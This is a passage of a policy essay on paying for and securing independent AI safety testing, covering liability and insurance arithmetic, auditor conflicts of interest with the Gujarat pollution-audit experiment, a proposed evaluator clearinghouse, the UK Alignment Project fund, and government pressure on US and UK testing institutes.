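With a tax credit, taxpayers pay for part of the safety work, including work the developer would have done anyway. With liability or a mutual insurer, the developer pays for the tools and premiums, and the cost falls on its shareholders or, if it can raise its prices, on its customers. If a disaster causes losses larger than the company or the insurance fund can cover, victims and taxpayers bear the rest.

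Suppose a developer with $40 billion to lose causes $100 billion of harm, and the courts hold it fully responsible. The mutual in the table provides $2 billion, and the nuclear-style cap is $16.3 billion.

| Arrangement | The developer at fault | Shared insurance | Left for victims or taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, with or without a tax credit | $40 billion | None | $60 billion |
| Liability and a mutual | $40 billion | $2 billion | $58 billion |
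| Nuclear-style fund and cap | Its share of the fund | $16.3 billion | $83.7 billion |

The nuclear-style system leaves the most harm uncompensated in this case because its liability cap protects a rich developer's remaining assets. If the developer were a start-up with $5 billion, the system would be better for victims, who would get $16.3 billion from the fund instead of $5 billion from the company. A government could get both advantages by requiring the fund without capping the at-fault developer's liability.

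A government could charge developers for a promise to cover the remaining $83.7 billion. If the chance of having to pay the full amount were 1 in 10,000 a year, a fair price would be about $8.4 million a year, which leading developers could easily afford. If the chance were 1 in 100, it would be $837 million. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, but if the government charged nothing, taxpayers would be insuring the industry for free.

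## Who should build the tools when someone else pays

A levy or an insurance premium can make a developer pay for safety work without letting it choose who does that work. Who does the work matters most when it involves looking for flaws in the developer's own product.

| Builder | Access to the newest models | Skill | Speed | Secrecy | Freedom from the payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | Highest on its own models | Fast | Keeps its own secrets but lacks the state's | None when it pays |
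| Government laboratory | Early, if developers agree | High in a few fields | Quick to run a test, slow to build one | Can hold classified material | Free of developers' money, but exposed to ministers |
| University | Mostly models that anyone can use | Deepest in basic research | Slow | Usually weak, because its staff publish | High, if no single donor dominates |
| Independent firm or non-profit | Whatever the developer allows | High, in small teams | Fast | Depends on the contract | Low if the developer picks it, higher if somebody else does |

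The developer has an advantage over other builders in almost everything except independence. It should build its own filters, even if a government pays for them, because a filter has to work inside the developer's service and outsiders can test it by attacking it.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but first spent five months building the network for the test. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though companies pay more. Universities work on a much longer timescale. Alain and Bengio published their probes in 2016, and ten years later Anthropic described a filter that used them. That is a good result for basic research, but it is too slow when a model has to be tested this month.

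Independent evaluators depend on what a developer lets them see. The European Union has tried to improve their access through a code of practice. Under the code, developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" are expected to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Even with free access, evaluators still need someone to pay their staff.

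A government and a private firm can also split the job. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement under which the US government's testing institute, CAISI's predecessor, would help create the tests and Scale would run them. This combines public control of the questions with a private firm's speed. But in June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale, so a tester that is independent when a government hires it may not stay independent.

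Another hybrid is a laboratory that the government sponsors but does not run. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, by the Federation of American Scientists (a US science policy group), proposes one for the Department of Commerce. The laboratory would have a long-term partnership with the department and the flexibility of a private organisation. Its independence should help it give objective advice, although it would still have a reason to please its only sponsor.

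### When the developer hires its own tester

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also promised to set up internal safety teams by the same day and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January.

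An auditor that depends on its client for next year's work has a reason to be lenient. Suppose the client is worth $M$ in future profit, and an honest report of a serious problem raises the chance of losing that client by $d$. Suppose also that a false report has a chance $c$ of coming to light, which would cost the auditor $L$ in penalties and lost business. A purely self-interested auditor reports honestly only if

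$$cL > dM$$

An auditor might expect $10 million in profit from a client, at $2 million a year for five years. If an honest report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, its expected cost is $3 million. If a falsely lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $20 million, its expected cost is $1 million, which makes it the better business decision.

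The inequality suggests two ways to remove the auditor's incentive to lie. If the client cannot choose its auditor, $d$ falls to zero and the auditor gains nothing from leniency. If somebody repeats enough of the auditor's work to raise the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected cost of lying is $4 million, which is more than the auditor gains from it.

The problem could be especially bad in AI because auditors have so few potential clients. An auditor that offends one of the six companies that made the pledge may lose a sixth of its likely market.

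Credit ratings provide a fairly clean test of how much the payer matters. Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which grade the safety of bonds, originally charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's ratings were lower. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The timing is hard to explain without the change in who paid, though it does not prove that the higher ratings were wrong.

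People who sell audits share the concern. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" and calls the gap a loophole in the White House's agreement with the companies. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a technology auditor argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Established audit firms often gain from rules that keep newcomers out, but the two writers' worry about price is still reasonable, because a developer that only needs to show it has an auditor can pick the cheapest.

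Disclosure would help readers judge a report, though it would not remove the auditor's incentive. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined reports on AI evaluations and found that most left out important context such as the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. It proposes a standard summary that also covers what the evaluators tested, what access they had and who reviewed the work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

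The best evidence on how to fix the conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, but let each plant choose and pay the firm. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Of the 473 plants in the experiment, 233 were randomly assigned to a new system and the other 240 kept the old one.

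Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not reward or punish the auditor for what the report said. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements. Technical staff who did not work for the auditors then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been more accurate earned more.

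The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particulates (dust and soot) broke the legal limit, but in the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the values the auditors reported were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, rather than a few dishonest firms. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

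The experiment's main weakness as a guide to policy is that the researchers changed several things at once. The package worked, but the experiment cannot show how well random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements or the higher fee.

Most of the package could be copied in AI, and the repeat measurements might be easier. Suppose an auditor falsifies a share $f$ of its test results, and a second team repeats $k$ of them at random. The chance that the second team repeats at least one false result is

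$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

If the auditor falsified one result in ten, a second team that repeated 20 of them would have an 88% chance of including at least one false result. The 20 runs would cost about $3,400 at $168 each, the typical cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's simulated network. Because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, a single mismatch wouldn't prove fraud, but it would be a reason to check the records of the original run.

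Random assignment is harder with so few testers. A firm that is good at testing for hacking risks may know nothing about biological viruses, so a government would have to draw at random from the firms qualified for each job. If only one firm qualified, the draw would achieve nothing. Each new tester also gains access to valuable secrets, which makes frequent rotation a security risk.

The largest difference is legal. Gujarat had a numerical limit on particulates and a regulator that could punish a plant for exceeding it. An honest report could therefore get a plant punished, which is probably why pollution fell. AI developers in the United States and Britain have no comparable limit on how well a model may hack, so independent auditors might produce more honest reports without making any model safer.

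### A clearinghouse for AI evaluators

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a system similar to Gujarat's. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote it, want the US government to create a clearinghouse between developers and the firms that test their models. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors that met minimum standards and assign one to each job, so developers would not choose their own auditors.

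The money would come from an opt-in fee on the industry. Garcia and Siegel Singh want the fee to give new audit firms a steady income, so that the firms do not have to seek work from individual developers. They compare the plan to financial auditing, in which private auditors check company accounts under the supervision of an independent board.

The plan's most obvious weakness is that the fee is optional. As with the US government's voluntary hacking tests, a developer with something to hide could stay out. Developers that join would also keep some power over the clearinghouse, because they could leave. If two of five equal payers left after harsh reports, it would lose 40% of its budget unless the others paid more, and it would know this when deciding how strict to be. A government could discourage leaving by buying AI services only from companies that take part, but this would have little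 effect on a developer with no interest in government work.

Demanding accreditation standards might leave only two or three approved firms that charge high prices and all know the same clients, while weak standards would give poor audits an official stamp. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a developer sued by victims of an accident might point to an undemanding audit in its defense.

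The clearinghouse plan's four main recommendations do not include repeat testing, which was an important part of the Gujarat package. But the plan does call for direct government oversight of audit firms, and the overseers could repeat a sample of tests.

That oversight carries a political risk. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that private auditors should do the technical work because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse they propose to accredit auditors and assign their work would also be federal, so an administration that could influence a testing agency could influence the clearinghouse too.

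The clearinghouse is one of many proposals, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys others from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. Koivula and Tlaie would avoid the political risk by having an independent non-profit run their pooled fund, with advice from companies and civil society. Assessors would need a record of attacking models to find their weaknesses, and good security of their own. The AI Safety Fund is a precedent, since a non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. An independent administrator may also reduce the competition-law problems that arise when competing companies pool money.

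Ministers have less power over the private fund, but donors have more because they can stop giving. A compulsory fee set by law and paid to a non-profit would solve much of both problems, because the legislature would decide how much developers owed, and neither the developers nor the administration would choose the testers. But it would be much harder to pass than a voluntary scheme.

### The Alignment Project

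Britain already has a pooled fund for safety research. The Alignment Project, run by AISI, pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at more than £27 million and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The average would be about £450,000 per project if those 60 used all the money.

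The published contributions account for less than half of the total.

| Kind of funder | Funders | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI and cloud companies | OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| | Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in computing credits, offered at the launch in July 2025 |
| | Anthropic, Microsoft | None |
| Public bodies | UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, Australia's AI Safety Institute | None |
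| Research institutes, philanthropies and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None |

The total may include Amazon's credits, in which case the researchers have less cash than the headline figure. Without the other amounts, outsiders can't calculate how much of the fund comes from taxpayers and how much from companies that sell AI.

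The grants begin with a public list of research questions. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try. The questions range from theory to experiments, and researchers can propose ideas not on the list. They apply for money, and those who succeed can also get computing power and advice from AISI's scientists.

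An expert advisory board leads the project. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the probes in Anthropic's filter, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The government's announcement names the board but does not include rules for scoring applications or identify who makes the final decision.

The arrangement gives researchers some protection from donors. AISI acts as an intermediary, so researchers do not have to ask OpenAI for money. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the total. If it withdrew, the fund would lose the equivalent of 12 average grants, which would hurt the project but not close it. The conflict of interest is also milder than in an audit, because a researcher who studies new training methods is not judging whether a donor's latest model is fit to sell.

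A donor can still influence which questions researchers study, even without seeing their applications. On its research page, AISI suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists of problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. That is sensible, since those organisations know the field well, but a developer's list would be unlikely to include a project on whether companies should stop training larger models.

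Board members' personal ties to AI companies also matter. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Few experts have no such ties, so banning everyone who does would weaken the board. It would be better to publish the ties and exclude members from decisions that affect their employers or their employers' competitors. The announcement mentions no such rule and no limit on what a donor can ask for.

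The same problem arises in the leadership of funding agencies. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair. ARIA and Anthropic both back the Alignment Project. The MP Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether any conflict could be too serious to manage by having Clifford step out of particular decisions. She had good reason to ask, because a chair can influence an agency's priorities without voting on grants.

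Cavanaugh and Camilleri raise a more practical objection. They think AISI should avoid overloading its technical staff with duties and should not, for example, become a research funder. AISI already funds research, and advising 60 projects takes time from the people who test models. A research council might therefore be better placed to run the fund, with AISI helping to choose the topics.

### Pressure on public testers

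Taking developers' money out of testing does not by itself make the testers independent. A government can weaken the independence of its own testers, as the American centre, CAISI, shows. The centre is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, November 2026).

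Critics quoted in the report fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, and the account of the new reporting line comes from two anonymous sources. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the small centre more attention and money.

It is clearer that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August. By comparison, the US road safety agency publishes its crash test results, so buyers can use them and engineers can dispute them. The centre has also lacked a permanent head for most of the year. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now runs both.

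The White House's wider testing scheme for advanced models is no more open. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the government will not disclose the criteria, the companies that take part or the outside partners who get early access. So independent researchers cannot check the process. The government needs to keep the details of hacking tests secret because attackers could use them as instructions, but that reason does not apply to the names of the companies or the general standard for passing.

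AISI's problem is getting access to models. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the administration also wanted to make sure US systems were secure first.

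The administration later reversed its decision, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, so a 17-day gap could easily cover all the time available before a release. Although British taxpayers had paid for the testers and the developers had been willing to cooperate, a foreign government could stop the work with a request.

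In 2024, an earlier Commons committee was already worried about reports that AISI could not access some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly.

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that AISI, which relies on voluntary cooperation, cannot count on seeing a model before release or hearing about accidents. It also cannot make a company act when the two disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee praised AISI's work but listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers over access, the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and the lack of any power to halt a release.

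A British law could require developers to submit a model before selling it in the United Kingdom. Its reach would be limited because, as the committee acknowledges, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. If the US government told a developer not to share a model and the British government required sharing before sale, the developer would have to delay its British launch or disobey one of the two governments. A delay would hurt British customers. If a company used a model only inside its own American laboratories, Britain would have no sale to block.

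Compulsion could also make developers less cooperative. A developer that shares a model voluntarily may send engineers to help or provide a version without safeguards, but under a legal order it may provide only the minimum required and involve its lawyers. Parliament could reduce this risk by defining the minimum carefully, including which version the testers get and how many days they have with it, and letting AISI negotiate for anything more.

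If AISI had more power, it would also need more scrutiny. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter to AISI's director, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet, and had then offered a date when its members were away. If AISI had to publish a summary of each test within a fixed time, with dangerous details removed, MPs could examine the summaries without waiting for a meeting. It would also be obvious if a future government told the institute to stop publishing.
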